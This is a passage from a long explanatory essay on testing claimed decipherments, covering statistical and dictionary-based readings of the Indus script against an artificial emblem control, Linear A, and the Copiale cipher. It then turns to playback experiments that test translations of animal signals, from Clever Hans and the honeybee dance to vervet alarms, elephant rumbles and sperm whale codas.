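| Effective choices for a sign, given the one before | 26.7 | 25.8 |
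| Deleted signs that were among the likeliest candidates | 74% | 85% |

The number of "effective choices" is how many equally likely signs would leave a reader just as uncertain. In both systems, knowing the previous sign cuts this number by more than half. SIGIL's conditional entropy was 3.6 nats (a nat is about 1.4 bits), between 2.4 for English letters and 3.9 for English words.

Another research team had used a statistical classifier to argue that the carved symbols of the Picts, a people of early medieval Scotland, were writing. The classifier labeled SIGIL "writing: syllables", but it gives the same label to a series of dice rolls and mistakes a series of English words for letters.

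Rao and colleagues had also found that Indus inscriptions from West Asia had very low probability under a model trained on homeland texts. They took this as a sign that people abroad had adapted the system to other uses. Inscriptions from a fictional trading post in SIGIL showed a similar gap in probability, mainly because they contain local gods and other emblems absent from the homeland texts.

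Raghavendra designed SIGIL with the published statistics in view. This is fair for a counterexample, because one emblem system that passes is enough to show that signs can pass without recording a language, but it would spoil a test of how well the statistics predict. SIGIL also does not show how many real emblem systems would pass. If nearly every language had some property and only one emblem system in a thousand had it, the property would still be good evidence of writing. None of the studies he evaluated measured those proportions, and neither did he. The Indus signs could therefore still be writing, but these statistics can't establish that they are.

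### A Sanskrit key

In *A cryptanalytic decipherment of the Indus script*, yajnadevam (2024) treats all the inscriptions as one long enciphered message in Sanskrit and reports being able to read every one of them with the key. The method uses a dictionary to identify one sign at a time. In the paper's English example, a three-sign inscription that begins with the same sign twice must be "eel", which identifies E and L. Another inscription has L, an unknown sign and E, so it is "lee", "lie" or "lye". A third has the unknown sign followed by two Ls. Only "ill" fits, so the unknown sign is I. A wrong value should soon produce strings that are not words.

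How well this works depends on the dictionary. If it also contains "ooh" and "eek", the first inscription no longer has a unique solution. For the Sanskrit reading, yajnadevam began with a sign shaped like a jar, which one inscription repeats three times. The three jars could be read as *jajaja* ("I fought") or *lalala* ("I enjoyed"), but yajnadevam chose *ananan*, partly because a seal with a single jar can then be read as *ana*. Dictionaries leave out many inflected and compound forms, so the method allows the reader to add them when she gets stuck.

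The key also merges sounds that Sanskrit keeps apart. The signs for *t* can stand for *th*, *ṭ* or *ṭh* as well, and one group of signs covers *s*, *ś*, *ṣ* and *h*. Every consonant carries a short *a* unless a vowel sign follows, but the reader may sometimes drop that *a* to form a consonant cluster. The number of signs is partly a matter of choice too, since published lists range from about 20 to more than 700. The paper reduces a list of 417 signs to 76 basic forms by treating most of the others as variants or combinations. Sinha and Ashraf (2025) complain that such claims "often go to absurd lengths" to turn hundreds of signs into combinations of a few dozen.

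yajnadevam argues that the signs spell out sounds partly because 17% of the inscriptions contain a repeated sign, which would be surprising if the signs were emblems. But 13% of SIGIL's inscriptions also contain a repeated sign, sometimes because a doubled emblem marks emphasis or a double portion.

Prekshaa's *The Yajnadevam Paper on the Sindhu-Sarasvati Valley Script* points out that Yajnadevam's paper assumes, rather than concludes, that the inscriptions are in Sanskrit. Yajnadevam's paper does report trying a Tamil dictionary, which failed on inscriptions with doubled and tripled signs. It also argues more generally that nobody can force a message written in one language to read as another.

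### The same search on signs without sounds

Raghavendra tried a similar search on SIGIL, where every reading must be wrong. The Sanskrit paper's published code covers only 32 signs and leaves many steps open, so he filled in the gaps. His program gives each sign one letter, lets several signs share a letter, and uses no information about what the inscriptions mean. It looks for the key that lets the most inscriptions split completely into dictionary words.

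He applied these strict rules to English, Tamil and Sanskrit. He then ran Sanskrit again with looser rules like those in the Sanskrit paper, which merge similar sounds, make the short *a* optional and generate inflected forms automatically. That increased the Sanskrit dictionary from about 165,000 forms to 2.7 million. The table gives the percentage of inscriptions that split into words:

| | English | Tamil | Sanskrit | Sanskrit, looser rules |
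|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key fitted to all inscriptions | 83 | 68 | 88 | 97 |
| Key tested on held-out inscriptions | 74 | 44 | 61 | 93 |
| Random keys | 7 | 9 | 6 | 28 |

So signs with no sounds at all were largely "readable" in three unrelated languages. Under the looser rules, a reader could also choose among many readings, since the typical readable inscription split into words in 32 ways and one split in 17,280. Most of the gain from those rules came from the optional *a*, which alone raised coverage from 88% to 94% for a fixed key.

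The last column also shows a weakness in held-out tests. Under the looser rules, a key fitted to 70% of the inscriptions produced readings for 93% of the ones set aside for testing. If the rules allow nearly any reading, they will allow readings of new inscriptions too. Blegen's tablet was a much harder test because the words had to match its drawings.

Raghavendra fitted six keys under the looser rules, each to a different sample of the inscriptions. Each key could read more than 93.5% of the corpus, but on average two keys agreed on the sounds of only 9.3% of the signs. Agreement was 34% for signs that occurred at least 20 times and 1.6% for signs that occurred only once or twice, slightly worse than guessing among 49 possible sounds. This check needs no outside evidence, because it only involves fitting a proposed key again to part of the inscriptions and seeing whether the sign values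 change. If they do, the key was not recovered from the text, though a key that passes the check might still be wrong.

These percentages measure only whether an inscription can be split into words, not whether the words make sense together. An inscription with a single sign counted as fully readable because the sign, an emblem of the god Ibex-Flood, became the English word "I". A human decipherer would reject many such readings. The looser rules were not applied to English or Tamil, so their scores are not comparable with the 97% for Sanskrit. Raghavendra also warns that another reconstruction of the method could give different figures.

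### Is the output Sanskrit?

The Sanskrit paper relies on Shannon's unicity distance to rule out this kind of accident. It assumes that each of N signs stands for one of p sounds, and that a fraction ρ of the log p bits in each sign is redundant. The formula from the earlier section then becomes very simple:

U = (N × log p) / (ρ × log p) = N / ρ

In the paper, yajnadevam starts with 417 signs, subtracts 124 that are combinations of others, and adds 37 to allow for the merged sounds, which gives 330. With a redundancy of 0.7, the unicity distance is then about 471 signs. The 50 or so inscriptions with at least ten signs contain more text than that, so yajnadevam concludes that the reading is secure.

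The adjustment for merged sounds is too small because it counts them only once, but a reader who can take a sign as *t*, *th*, *ṭ* or *ṭh* has two bits of choice every time that sign occurs. With 48 sounds, the formula uses a redundancy of 3.9 bits per sign, so this choice alone would use up about half of it.

The formula also assumes that there is a message in the language. Raghavendra's version of the calculation uses 439 signs and gives a distance of 627. SIGIL is almost 22 times that distance and contains no message in any language.

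Finally, the redundancy figure describes meaningful Sanskrit, which is a much stricter standard than a string of dictionary entries. By the paper's numbers, a random key should turn five signs into meaningful Sanskrit about once in 750,000 tries. Under the looser rules, random keys split 28% of SIGIL's inscriptions into dictionary forms. The comparison is rough because some inscriptions have only one or two signs, but a difference this large means the calculation does not apply to readings accepted on dictionary matches alone. To use the calculation, yajnadevam would have to show that the readings are real Sanskrit sentences or phrases.

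Nehrdich (2025), who works on Sanskrit software, tested this in March and posted the result in the discussion that Farmer and Parpola later joined. He used a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammar by linking each word to the word it depends on. The links should form a tree with a single starting word and no loops. He counted how often the parser failed to build a valid tree, and also ran it on passages from three genuine Sanskrit texts and on other languages.

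The parser's error rates were below 10% for genuine Sanskrit but very high for the proposed Indus readings, close to the rate for random passages of German. It did considerably better even on Latin. Agnes Korn, another list member, replied that for her the 2004 paper had already settled the matter.

Nehrdich did the work in one evening and said it was not thorough enough to publish. His controls also came from long religious texts, while a real seal might carry only a name or a motto, which could be hard for the parser to analyze even in perfect Sanskrit. yajnadevam compares the inscriptions to seals from the Gupta period, which are later by roughly 2,000 years or more but would make a better control because they carry short Sanskrit phrases. If the parser handled those seals well and still failed on the Indus readings, the shortness of the texts would not explain the failure.

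A critic who writes as Ugrashravas published a reading of the US Constitution as Sanskrit after yajnadevam challenged him to decipher it with the same methods. According to Ugrashravas in *Dancing Goalposts*, yajnadevam responded by asking about Polish words instead. The reading shows that a determined reader can find Sanskrit in English, but Ugrashravas was trying to make the method look bad and may have applied its rules more loosely than the original paper did. SIGIL is the better control in this respect because a program applied rules fixed in advance.

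### Tamil names and scrambled seals

The reading that Siva Raj announced in November 2026 instead works from pictures to names. National Geographic reports that he began by asking Claude to decipher the script. Claude replied that this was impossible without something like the Rosetta Stone. Raj remembered that scholars had deciphered Linear B without one, asked how they had done it, and set out to imitate them.

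The result was the reading described in the first section, which assumes most signs stand for whole words and relies on a sign order of opener, middle, count and closer. Claude judged both what the signs depicted and which of the three languages had the best-fitting names, and it chose Tamil. Raj and his collaborators say they have deciphered 150 signs, which account for 86% of all legible ones.

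The study included a negative control, which many such claims lack. It scrambled the signs on the seals and tested each language again, on the reasoning that a real pattern should disappear. But scrambling mainly removes the order of the signs. The sign frequencies, the short texts and the freedom to interpret pictures stay the same. A method that uses sign order at all will tend to do worse on scrambled seals, whichever language supplies the words.

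Raghavendra's experiment shows the same effect on SIGIL. He kept the strict keys fixed and scrambled the signs within each inscription. The share of inscriptions that split into words fell from 83% to 72% in English, from 68% to 47% in Tamil and from 88% to 86% in Sanskrit. SIGIL contains no Tamil, yet someone who ran only the Tamil test would have seen the real inscriptions score clearly higher than the scrambled ones.

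One control test is to read the original seals in a rival language instead of Tamil, which keeps the order and frequencies of the signs the same. If the rival language works as well as Tamil, those features explain the success, and the result doesn't favor Tamil. If Tamil still works much better, the explanation is more likely to be something particular to Tamil, provided that the test allowed the same freedom in choosing readings for both languages.

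Raj compared three languages, but one of them was bound to score highest. On SIGIL, Sanskrit scored highest when the key could be fitted to all the inscriptions, and English scored highest on the held-out ones, although both were wrong. The comparison would be informative only if each language had the same number of names and the same number of words per picture, and if the rules for matching them were set before anyone saw the scores.

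Harsha Garlapati objected to this freedom after using Raj's code to "read" a seal in Japanese. He asked whether "picture-friendly" names could explain the result, since a language with many names that mean things like "fish" or "star" will fit a set of pictures well. One seal is enough to show that the code can produce a false reading. Comparing the scores for Japanese and Tamil across all the seals would show whether the code produces Japanese readings as often as Tamil ones.

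Claude's training data probably included published arguments that the Indus language was related to Tamil, some of which propose what particular signs depict. Its judgments about the pictures were therefore not independent of the theory under test. People who don't know the theory could describe the signs first, and a judge could then compare names with seals without knowing which language the names came from.

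The reading may also conflict with the sign order it relies on. Farmer wrote in 2025 that regularities in sign order are greatly exaggerated, and that anyone who took them seriously would have to rule out Sanskrit, Munda and all Dravidian languages, including Tamil.

### A Minoan prayer and a German secret society

Tom Di Mino's Semitic reading of Linear A, announced in June 2026, would benefit from a control test that uses rival sound values for the signs. AI Clambake reported that experts at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the reading, but gave no verdict from either. Cyrus Gordon published an earlier Semitic reading in 1957, but it never won wide acceptance.

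Linear A has 13 signs with no counterpart in Linear B, and none of them has an accepted sound. The word that Di Mino translates as "dwelling" occurs in a group of formulaic prayers, and his reading depends on the sound he chose for one of these signs. A researcher could try each of the other possible syllables for that sign and count how many produce a Semitic root that would suit a prayer. If a dozen do, the "dwelling" reading is weak evidence. She could then repeat the test with roots from an unrelated language.

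Machine-learning software has produced readings that hold up. In 2011 the computer scientist Kevin Knight, working with Beáta Megyesi and Christiane Schaefer, used it to solve the Copiale cipher, a 105-page handwritten book from 18th-century Germany. The book describes the rituals of a secret society, including an initiation in which the candidate must read a blank sheet of paper. yajnadevam cites the Copiale solution as a precedent for the Indus work.

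The book has about 75,000 characters of some 90 kinds, and each kind has the same value throughout. If each kind could stand for any of 26 letters, the key would contain about 420 bits. By Shannon's figures for English, roughly 130 characters would be enough to determine it, and the book is more than 500 times as long. The team worked out the key from a sample of 16 pages, so the rest of the book could serve as a held-out test. The result is continuous German prose, in which a wrong value for a common character would misspell words on almost every line. Anyone who reads German can apply the key to another page and check whether the sentences still make sense.

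## Playing signals back to animals

Biologists can test a translation of an animal signal by playing the signal to the animals and seeing whether they respond as the translation predicts. Anyone who reads German can check the Copiale solution, but no human natively understands whale or monkey signals, and the animals can't comment on a translation. With this test, biologists still risk supplying the meaning themselves, as many people once did with the horse Clever Hans.

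### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, exhibited a horse named Hans that answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans seemed able to add, tell the time and spell words from a numbered table of letters. In September 1904, a committee that included a zoo director, a circus owner and the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery. Hans often answered strangers correctly when von Osten was away, so secret signals from his owner couldn't explain his success.

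Stumpf's student Oskar Pfungst then tried questions whose answers the questioner did not know. When the questioner held up a number card without looking at it, Hans was right less than one time in ten, though he had been right nearly every time when the questioner had seen the card. In another test two men each whispered a number into his ear, so that nobody but Hans could know the sum, and he failed again. He also did badly when blinders hid the questioner from him.

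Pfungst noticed that people leaned forward slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and raised their heads very slightly when the taps reached the right number. Hans started tapping when they leaned forward and stopped when their heads moved. Pfungst then took the horse's part, asking visitors to think of a number and tapping with his hand. He could usually stop at the right number by watching them. Hardly any of them knew that they had moved.

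Hans was responding to a real signal, but the questioner was doing the arithmetic. Pfungst showed this by blinding, which means keeping anyone who could influence a result from knowing what it should be. An observer can influence an animal experiment by cueing the animal, as Hans's questioners did, or by interpreting an ambiguous movement as the expected one. A hidden loudspeaker prevents most cueing, but an observer who knows the expected response can still misread the animal's movements.

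### Designing a playback experiment

Suppose a researcher suspects that a bird's trill warns of hawks. Before the experiment, she writes down what the birds should do if she is right, such as crouch or dive into a bush within five seconds. She waits until no hawk is around, so that the birds can't be responding to one, and then plays a trill at its natural volume from a hidden loudspeaker.

Birds might take cover after any sudden noise, so in other trials she plays a control sound. Another call of the same species, similar in length and loudness, works well because it differs from the trill mainly in its proposed meaning. White noise would be a poor control, since birds might ignore it because it doesn't sound like a bird. She films every trial, and a colleague scores the films with the sound off, without knowing which call the birds heard.

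She also needs many recordings. If she plays one trill and one control call to 40 birds, she has 40 responses but has tested only one example of each call. That trill may have come from an unusually loud bird or have a crackle in the background. Counting the responses as 40 independent pieces of evidence about trills is called pseudoreplication, and the ornithologist Donald Kroodsma complained in 1989 that it was common in studies of birdsong. Suppose trills have no special meaning, and the trill and the control in each pair of recordings are equally likely to be the more alarming for some irrelevant reason. With one pair, the trill would come out ahead half the time, however many birds heard it. With ten pairs from different callers, it would come out ahead in all ten only once in 1,024 experiments.

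A missing response is harder to interpret. A bird might understand a call and carry on feeding, just as people who hear a weather forecast usually do nothing that an observer could measure.

Some playbacks have been too small to show what a call means. In 2021 researchers in Alaska played a recorded contact call 36 times to a humpback whale named Twain, who approached their boat and answered for about 20 minutes. Brenda McCowan and colleagues reported in 2023 that Twain had matched the changing intervals between the calls. But they tested one whale with one recording, so they could not tell whether another humpback sound would have had the same effect.

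### The honeybee dance

Biologists have verified their translation of the honeybee's dance far better than that of any other animal signal. A bee that has found good food returns to the dark hive and runs in a short straight line on the vertical comb, waggling her body, then circles back and repeats the run. In the 1940s the Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out that the angle between the run and straight up matches the angle between the food and the sun, as seen from the hive, and that the duration of the run gives the distance, at very roughly one second per kilometer. A bee that waggles for half a second at 40 degrees to the right of vertical has been feeding about 500 meters away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun.

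Von Frisch set out scented plates in different directions and found that most recruits (bees that had followed a dance) arrived near the place the dance indicated. In the late 1960s the American biologist Adrian Wenner and his colleagues argued that the recruits could have found the place by smell, because a dancer carries the scent of her food. In one of their experiments, foragers fed at unscented dishes while a scent the hive already knew came from another site, which no forager was visiting. Most of the recruits arrived at the scented site.

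Wenner accepted that a person could read the direction and distance of food from a bee's dance, but he doubted that bees did. An observer may be able to extract information that a signal's receivers never use. The same problem arises with AI models, where researchers intervene on the activations to test whether the model uses the information they can extract from them.

James Gould (1975) settled much of the dispute by making dancers and recruits measure the angle of the dance from different references. Bees normally measure it from the vertical, but if a bright lamp shines into the hive, they treat the lamp as the sun and measure from that instead. Gould painted over the three simple eyes on top of the dancers' heads, which made the dancers much less sensitive to light. They ignored the lamp and danced by gravity, while the recruits, whose eyes were unpainted, read the dance by the lamp.

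Suppose the food is 40 degrees to the right of the sun, so the dancer runs 40 degrees to the right of vertical. If the lamp is 60 degrees to the left of vertical, the run is 100 degrees to the right of the lamp. A recruit that measures the run's angle from the lamp should fly 100 degrees to the right of the sun and miss the food by 60 degrees. Gould's recruits went mainly to the predicted wrong place, and when he moved the lamp, they went somewhere else. The dancers had never been to these places, so they could not have brought back scents from them.

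Around 1990 Axel Michelsen and colleagues replaced the dancing honeybee with a mechanical one, made of brass and coated in beeswax, that waggled, vibrated its wing and released drops of sugar water. It recruited far fewer bees than a live dancer, but those that left the hive tended to search in the direction and at the distance the researchers had programmed. Some unnoticed behavior of live dancers could not have been guiding them.

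These experiments counted bees only where they arrived, so smell could still have guided part of the journey. Riley and colleagues (2005) attached radar transponders to recruits as they left the hive and tracked their whole flights. The bees flew fairly straight in the indicated direction for about the right distance and then began to search. The researchers also carried some recruits a couple of hundred meters away before releasing them. These bees flew the same direction and distance from the release point, which took them to a place with no food to smell. Few recruits found the feeder without scent, so Wenner was partly right about the last stretch of the flight.

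The bee dance allows an unusually demanding test because the translation predicts a number. A bee flying off at random would come within 15 degrees of the predicted direction one time in 12, whereas an animal choosing at random among three responses would give the predicted one a third of the time. Even so, the experiments don't show which English sentence is the right translation. "There is food over there" and "fly over there" both fit the results. Bees in a swarm also use the same dance for possible nest sites, so the word "food" comes from the circumstances rather than the dance.

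### Vervet alarm calls

Vervet monkeys in Amboseli, Kenya, give different calls when they see leopards, eagles and snakes. One explanation was that each call meant a particular predator. Another was that the calls expressed different degrees of fear, and the other monkeys looked around and saw the danger for themselves. Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler (1980) tested these explanations by playing recorded alarm calls from a hidden loudspeaker when no predator was present, and filming the monkeys before and after each playback.

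| Call played | Typical response of monkeys on the ground |
|---|---|
| Leopard alarm | Run into a tree |
| Eagle alarm | Look up or run into bushes |
| Snake alarm | Look down at the ground nearby |

The responses still depended on the type of call even when the researchers changed the calls' length and loudness, so the monkeys weren't simply reacting to how alarmed the caller sounded. Each response also suited the predator. A tree is a good refuge from a leopard, for example, but not from an eagle.

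In 2015 Tabitha Price, Julia Fischer and colleagues, including Cheney and Seyfarth, published a new acoustic analysis of vervet alarm calls. They could still sort the calls by predator, but some fell between the types, and monkeys also gave similar calls during aggressive encounters with one another. A vervet that hears a bark therefore probably needs context to interpret it. The 1980 playbacks remain good evidence of how the monkeys responded, but "leopard" now looks too narrow as a translation of the call.

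A listener would run into a tree whether an alarm call meant "leopard", "run into a tree", "danger on the ground" or "I'm frightened in the way that leopards frighten me". More playbacks can rule out some of these meanings. In the Ivory Coast, Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth (1999) played Diana monkeys two sounds five minutes apart. The monkeys called relatively little at a leopard's growl if they had first heard a male's leopard alarm, but called much more if they had first heard his eagle alarm. The growl and the leopard alarm sound nothing alike, so the monkeys must have connected them through the predator. An instruction to climb would not explain this well, but "leopard" and "there's a leopard nearby" both would.

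The same difficulty arises when the signals are English words. Pilcher (2026), in *We're now close to cracking the secret language of animals*, describes dogs that press buttons programmed with words. Researchers found that many dogs looked at the door after "outside", whether their owner or a stranger pressed the button. Critics replied that this does not show what the word means to the dog, which could be "outside", "the door is about to open" or "walk". *Overcoming bias* attributes part of the problem to a "code model", in which a signal is a packet of information that one animal encodes and another decodes. Biologists who look for one fixed meaning per call may overlook ambiguity and the effects of context, which we take for granted in human speech. Playing a call by itself from a loudspeaker makes this oversight more likely.

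### Names for elephants

Michael Pardo and colleagues (2024) proposed that African elephants call one another by something like names. They collected 469 low rumbles recorded in Kenya, made by 101 callers and addressed to 117 elephants. A computer classifier correctly identified the addressee from the sound of the rumble 27.5% of the time, compared with about 8% in a control analysis with meaningless acoustic data.

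The researchers also played recordings to 17 elephants. Each elephant heard two rumbles from the same caller, one originally addressed to that elephant and one addressed to another. On average, the elephants were quicker to approach the loudspeaker and to call back when the rumble had been addressed to them. Using the same caller for both recordings was a good control because elephants recognize one another's voices.

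The evidence for names is weaker than it first appears. The classifier got almost three-quarters of the rumbles wrong, although this could be because elephants, like people, don't use a name every time they speak. The rumbles might also differ because a caller uses a different tone with her calf than with her sister. This difference could help the classifier, and the tone might even make the calf respond faster. The best way to distinguish names from tone would be to play both elephants a rumble addressed to elephant A and one addressed to elephant B. If the rumbles contained names, each elephant should respond more strongly to the one addressed to it. If one rumble had a more inviting tone, both elephants should respond more strongly to that one.

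Pardo and colleagues could not find the part of a rumble that contained the name. They also had only limited evidence that different callers used the same sound for the same elephant, as people normally do with a name. Their playback experiment used 17 elephants, so a larger one could easily give different results.

Dolphins provide a stronger case. Each bottlenose dolphin develops its own signature whistle when young, so researchers know the proposed name before they start. In 2013 Stephanie King and Vincent Janik played wild dolphins computer-made copies of signature whistles that kept the melody but not the features of any individual's voice. The dolphins often called back when they heard a copy of their own whistle, but seldom when they heard other whistles. Researchers can't yet make such copies for elephants because they don't know which part of a call to copy.

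### Sperm whale codas in late 2026

Sperm whales exchange codas, which are short series of clicks such as "click… click… click-click-click". Sharma and colleagues (2024) described codas with four features: rhythm, tempo, rubato (a gradual change in duration from one coda to the next) and ornamentation (an extra click). *Dual-Channel Contrastive Encoding of Sperm Whale Coda* (2026) reports that these features form at least 143 frequently used combinations. Sharma and colleagues called this system a phonetic alphabet, which is a claim about how codas are organized, not what they mean.

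Cordivari (2026), in *Calibrating exchange-level claims about sperm whale codas against surrogates*, tested part of that claim on the same public data after registering his predictions. As a negative control, he made artificial versions of the recordings in which each whale's timing no longer depended on the other whales' timing. The claim about rubato held up well, although he had predicted it would not, but ornamentation did not meet his criterion for marking the edges of a sequence.

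Cordivari also found that the tempos of different whales tended to change together, with a correlation of 0.30. The artificial recordings produced the same correlation with no interaction between the whales, so it does not show that the whales were listening and adjusting to each other. He concluded that rubato is real but that nobody has shown that whales use it to communicate.

The whales did not take turns as people do, either. In 13.6% of neighboring pairs, a coda started within two seconds after another whale finished, compared with 23.4% when each whale's own intervals were shuffled. So the whales either overlapped more than expected or waited longer. These results assume that the animals were fairly close together, because sound takes time to travel and the data record only when each click arrived.

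*WhaleLM*, a study using a language model for codas, reports that the codas in an exchange depend on up to eight earlier ones, which is further evidence of organization. According to R&D World, the model also predicted what whales were doing with 72% accuracy and what they would do next with 86% accuracy. These figures mean little unless we know how common each behavior was. If whales dived in 80% of cases, a program that always answered "dive" would be right 80% of the time. Even a real link between codas and diving would not show whether a coda causes other whales to dive or excited whales simply sound different before diving.

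### Clicks, clacks and vowels

The most disputed finding is about the sound of the clicks. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) removed the silences between clicks and looked for formants, the frequency bands that resonate most strongly. In human speech, formants distinguish "ah" from "ee". Some codas had one formant below 10,000 hertz, which the team called *a*-codas, and others had two, which they called *i*-codas.

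Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new* reports several objections to comparing whale clicks to vowels. The marine biologist Luke Rendell called the comparison "completely nonsense". He pointed out that each click consists of several pulses, which can produce similar ripples in a recording, and that there was no evidence that whales respond to the difference. King thought the pattern might be a by-product of arousal. Denise Herzing, who studies dolphins, found the work worth pursuing but feared the word "vowel" would make people imagine something like human language.

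Beguš and colleagues had tried to rule out artifacts. All the clicks matched in about 78% of codas, which they took as a sign that whales control the sound. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a coda is so short that the whale's depth or excitement would barely change during it. Depth is a particular concern because it correlated at 0.59 with the clicks' main frequency. The stronger evidence is that whales switched between the two types from one coda to the next, and that when two whales wore recorders at the same time, both devices picked up nearly the same pattern. Beguš told Science News that the team had also found the pattern in other laboratories' recordings but had not yet published that work.

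*The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, April 2026) reported that the types follow rules. About half of the "click… click… click-click-click" codas were of each type, while *a*-codas dominated in other rhythms. *We're one step closer to understanding the sperm whale 'alphabet'* (Kemeny, 2026) adds that when a whale switched types, the first click of the new coda was more likely than later ones to keep the old type. Something similar happens in human speech when one sound affects the next. But an air sac that takes a moment to change shape could produce the same pattern, whether or not the difference matters to whales. Beguš told Scientific American that the team did not know for certain whether the vowels carry meaning (*Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language*).

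Observers have also linked codas to events. *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* (Bassi, 2026) reports that several whales shortened the gaps between their clicks and favored one click pattern when vessels were around. *Studies documenting rare sperm whale birth and ancient cooperative care released* (Harvard SEAS) describes shifts in vocal style at key moments of a birth. These links are reasonable places to look for meaning, but a call can change during an event without referring to it, just as a person's voice changes near a noisy road.

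### A machine that makes codas

Researchers could test the vowels directly by playing whales an *a*-coda and an *i*-coda with identical timing and seeing whether they responded differently. They would need many examples of each, and people who did not know which type had been played would have to score the responses. Real recordings differ in too many other ways, so the researchers would probably have to synthesize the codas.

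Paradise, Muralikrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *WhAM*, built a model that might one day generate signals to play back to sperm whales. They started with a network trained on about 800,000 music tracks, then trained it further on animal sounds and finally on about 10,000 codas, the short patterns of clicks that sperm whales exchange. WhAM makes a new coda by hiding parts of a recording and filling the gaps with plausible sounds. It can also turn other sounds into codas. Fishman, in *We Are One Step Closer to Understanding Whales. What Now?*, snapped her fingers into a laptop and got back a series of whale clicks.

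The researchers call this translation, but they specify that they mean only the sound. They measured how far each set of sounds was from real codas, using a score on which two sets of real codas differed by 0.21. After WhAM converted them, the calls of four other species and random digital beeps all scored below 0.21. The output was therefore convincingly whale-like even when the input contained no message, which makes it the acoustic counterpart of a hallucinated translation.

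Five experts could tell real codas from synthetic ones better than chance, although they mistook 36% of the real ones for synthetic. Fishman reports that they noticed odd volumes, unnatural background noise and rhythms closer to the ones whales use for sonar. Whales might notice such faults too, and researchers could then mistake a response to a fault for a response to a vowel. Paradise and colleagues say that the synthetic codas may not yet be good enough for playback.

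Project CETI has not tested a proposed meaning on whales. Its current research consists of listening and translation, without playback, according to Wild Dolphin Project's *Listening to Leviathan*. Project CETI also invites the public to record messages about whales, but its *Listen to the whales* explains that these stay on land. Biologists have good evidence that codas help identify a whale's clan, but Beguš and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had established what a coda refers to more specifically. Work published since then has reported more patterns and contexts but has not tested meanings.

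### What would count as talking to animals

In 2023 the biologists Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi proposed three criteria for the "Doctor Dolittle challenge" of communicating with animals. First, researchers must use the animal's own signals instead of teaching it new ones. Second, they must do so in several contexts, not just courtship or alarm. Third, the animal must respond measurably, as it would to a member of its own species. Dogs that press buttons fail the first criterion because people taught them those signals. The robot bee fails only the second, because it can communicate about little besides where to fly. WhAM produces sounds close to whale signals, but no published experiment has yet shown a whale responding to them.

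The Coller Dolittle Prize rewards progress in this direction. Its 2025 winner, Laela Sayigh, studies dolphins in Sarasota Bay, Florida. Pilcher reports that Sayigh's team found 20 types of whistle that several dolphins share, which makes them unlikely to be names. The team played some of these whistles underwater and filmed the dolphins' responses with drones. They have tentatively described one whistle as an alarm and another as a query, made when something unexpected happens. Researchers can check the "alarm" interpretation by seeing whether dolphins move away, but it is harder to say what dolphins should do after a query.

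Julie Elie won a prize in 2026 for her work on zebra finches, which have about 11 types of call. She rewarded the birds for classifying calls correctly. Greenwood (2026) reports in *AI could help humans "talk" to birds* that the finches confused calls with similar meanings more often than calls that only sounded alike. This is valuable because the birds, not a person or a program, grouped the calls. But people had assigned the meanings by watching when birds made each call. Finches may also associate two calls just because they often hear them in the same situations.

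Sorting calls by sound alone would be much quicker, but it can group them badly. ynet's *מחקר ישראלי* (2026) describes how Yovel's team tested this approach on the calls of toddlers who could not yet speak properly, because adults know at least roughly what these calls mean. The calls expressed distress, addressed a parent or asked for food. The team grouped them using a traditional acoustic method and two neural networks, one trained on animal sounds and the other on adult speech. The networks did better than the traditional method, but they still put calls with different meanings together and separated calls with the same meaning. They also did not detect the growing urgency in a series of calls, which people hear easily. Researchers have little reason to trust a method's groups of whale or bat calls if it can't correctly group calls whose meaning they already know.

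The Earth Species Project, a nonprofit, builds models that cover many species. Its AVES model learns from unlabeled recordings, and Paradise and colleagues found it better than WhAM at classifying codas. A later model, NatureLM-audio, answers written questions about a recording, such as which species is calling. It learned from sounds that people had described, so it can apply their categories to new recordings much faster than they could. That is useful for fieldwork, but even a fluent answer about what a call means would depend on those descriptions.

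Several biologists think the goal of talking to animals is a mistake. *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* (2026) quotes King as saying that researchers do animals "a disservice" by asking whether people will ever speak dolphin. She would rather understand dolphin communication on its own terms. Joyce Poole, who worked on the elephant name study, called talking to animals "kind of gimmicky". Rendell objected to organizations that treat decoding as inevitable, and warned that similar overconfidence had damaged the field before. None of them rejects AI as a tool, though King still has her students match photographs of dolphin fins by hand because they learn about the animals' behavior as they do it.

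### The cost to the animals

A playback experiment deceives its subjects. Animals that hear a false alarm stop feeding and run, and some may leave a safe place for a dangerous one. According to Fishman, whales have fallen silent, swum away or charged research boats after playbacks. The deception can also affect the animal whose voice the researchers use. In the 1980s Cheney and Seyfarth repeatedly played one vervet's call about a neighboring group when no such group was there, and the other monkeys soon began to ignore her.

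These problems limit the evidence researchers can collect. They need many recordings and many animals to avoid pseudoreplication, but each trial disturbs the animals and may teach them to ignore the signal. A successful translation would create further risks. César Rodríguez-Garavito, a legal scholar at New York University, warned in *Can AI really help us 'talk' to animals?* that people could use AI to lure or manipulate animals. His program has published an ethical framework for such technology.

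Fishman reports that CETI's scientists hope to try many experiments on WhAM before disturbing any whales. This could help them choose which codas to play, but because WhAM learned only from sound, it can predict which clicks are likely to come next but not whether a whale would dive, approach or flee. Paradise and colleagues would avoid playback in the early stages and judge a translator by whether its output makes more sense in the original order than when shuffled.

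## Judging a translation by whether it makes sense in order

Paradise and colleagues designed a test called ShufflEval to catch hallucinated translations, which other reference-free scoring methods often miss. It uses only a translator's English output, so researchers could run it on old whale recordings without approaching any whales.

### Why fluent translations score too well

The first section contains three English versions of a Santali passage. GPT-5's version, about the railway line in Patna, is faithful. Two older models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, made theirs up. GPT-4's version, about the Sarna religion, is convincing at first glance. It stays on its subject throughout and includes headings, dates and census figures.

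Such inventions can also mislead an automatic judge. Paradise and colleagues had a model rate translations of whole articles by reading only the English output. More than 94% of the translations by GPT-5 and by a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, scored at least 90 out of 100, and GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-5. But many of GPT-4o-mini's high-scoring translations scored zero when the researchers compared them with the English versions of the articles.

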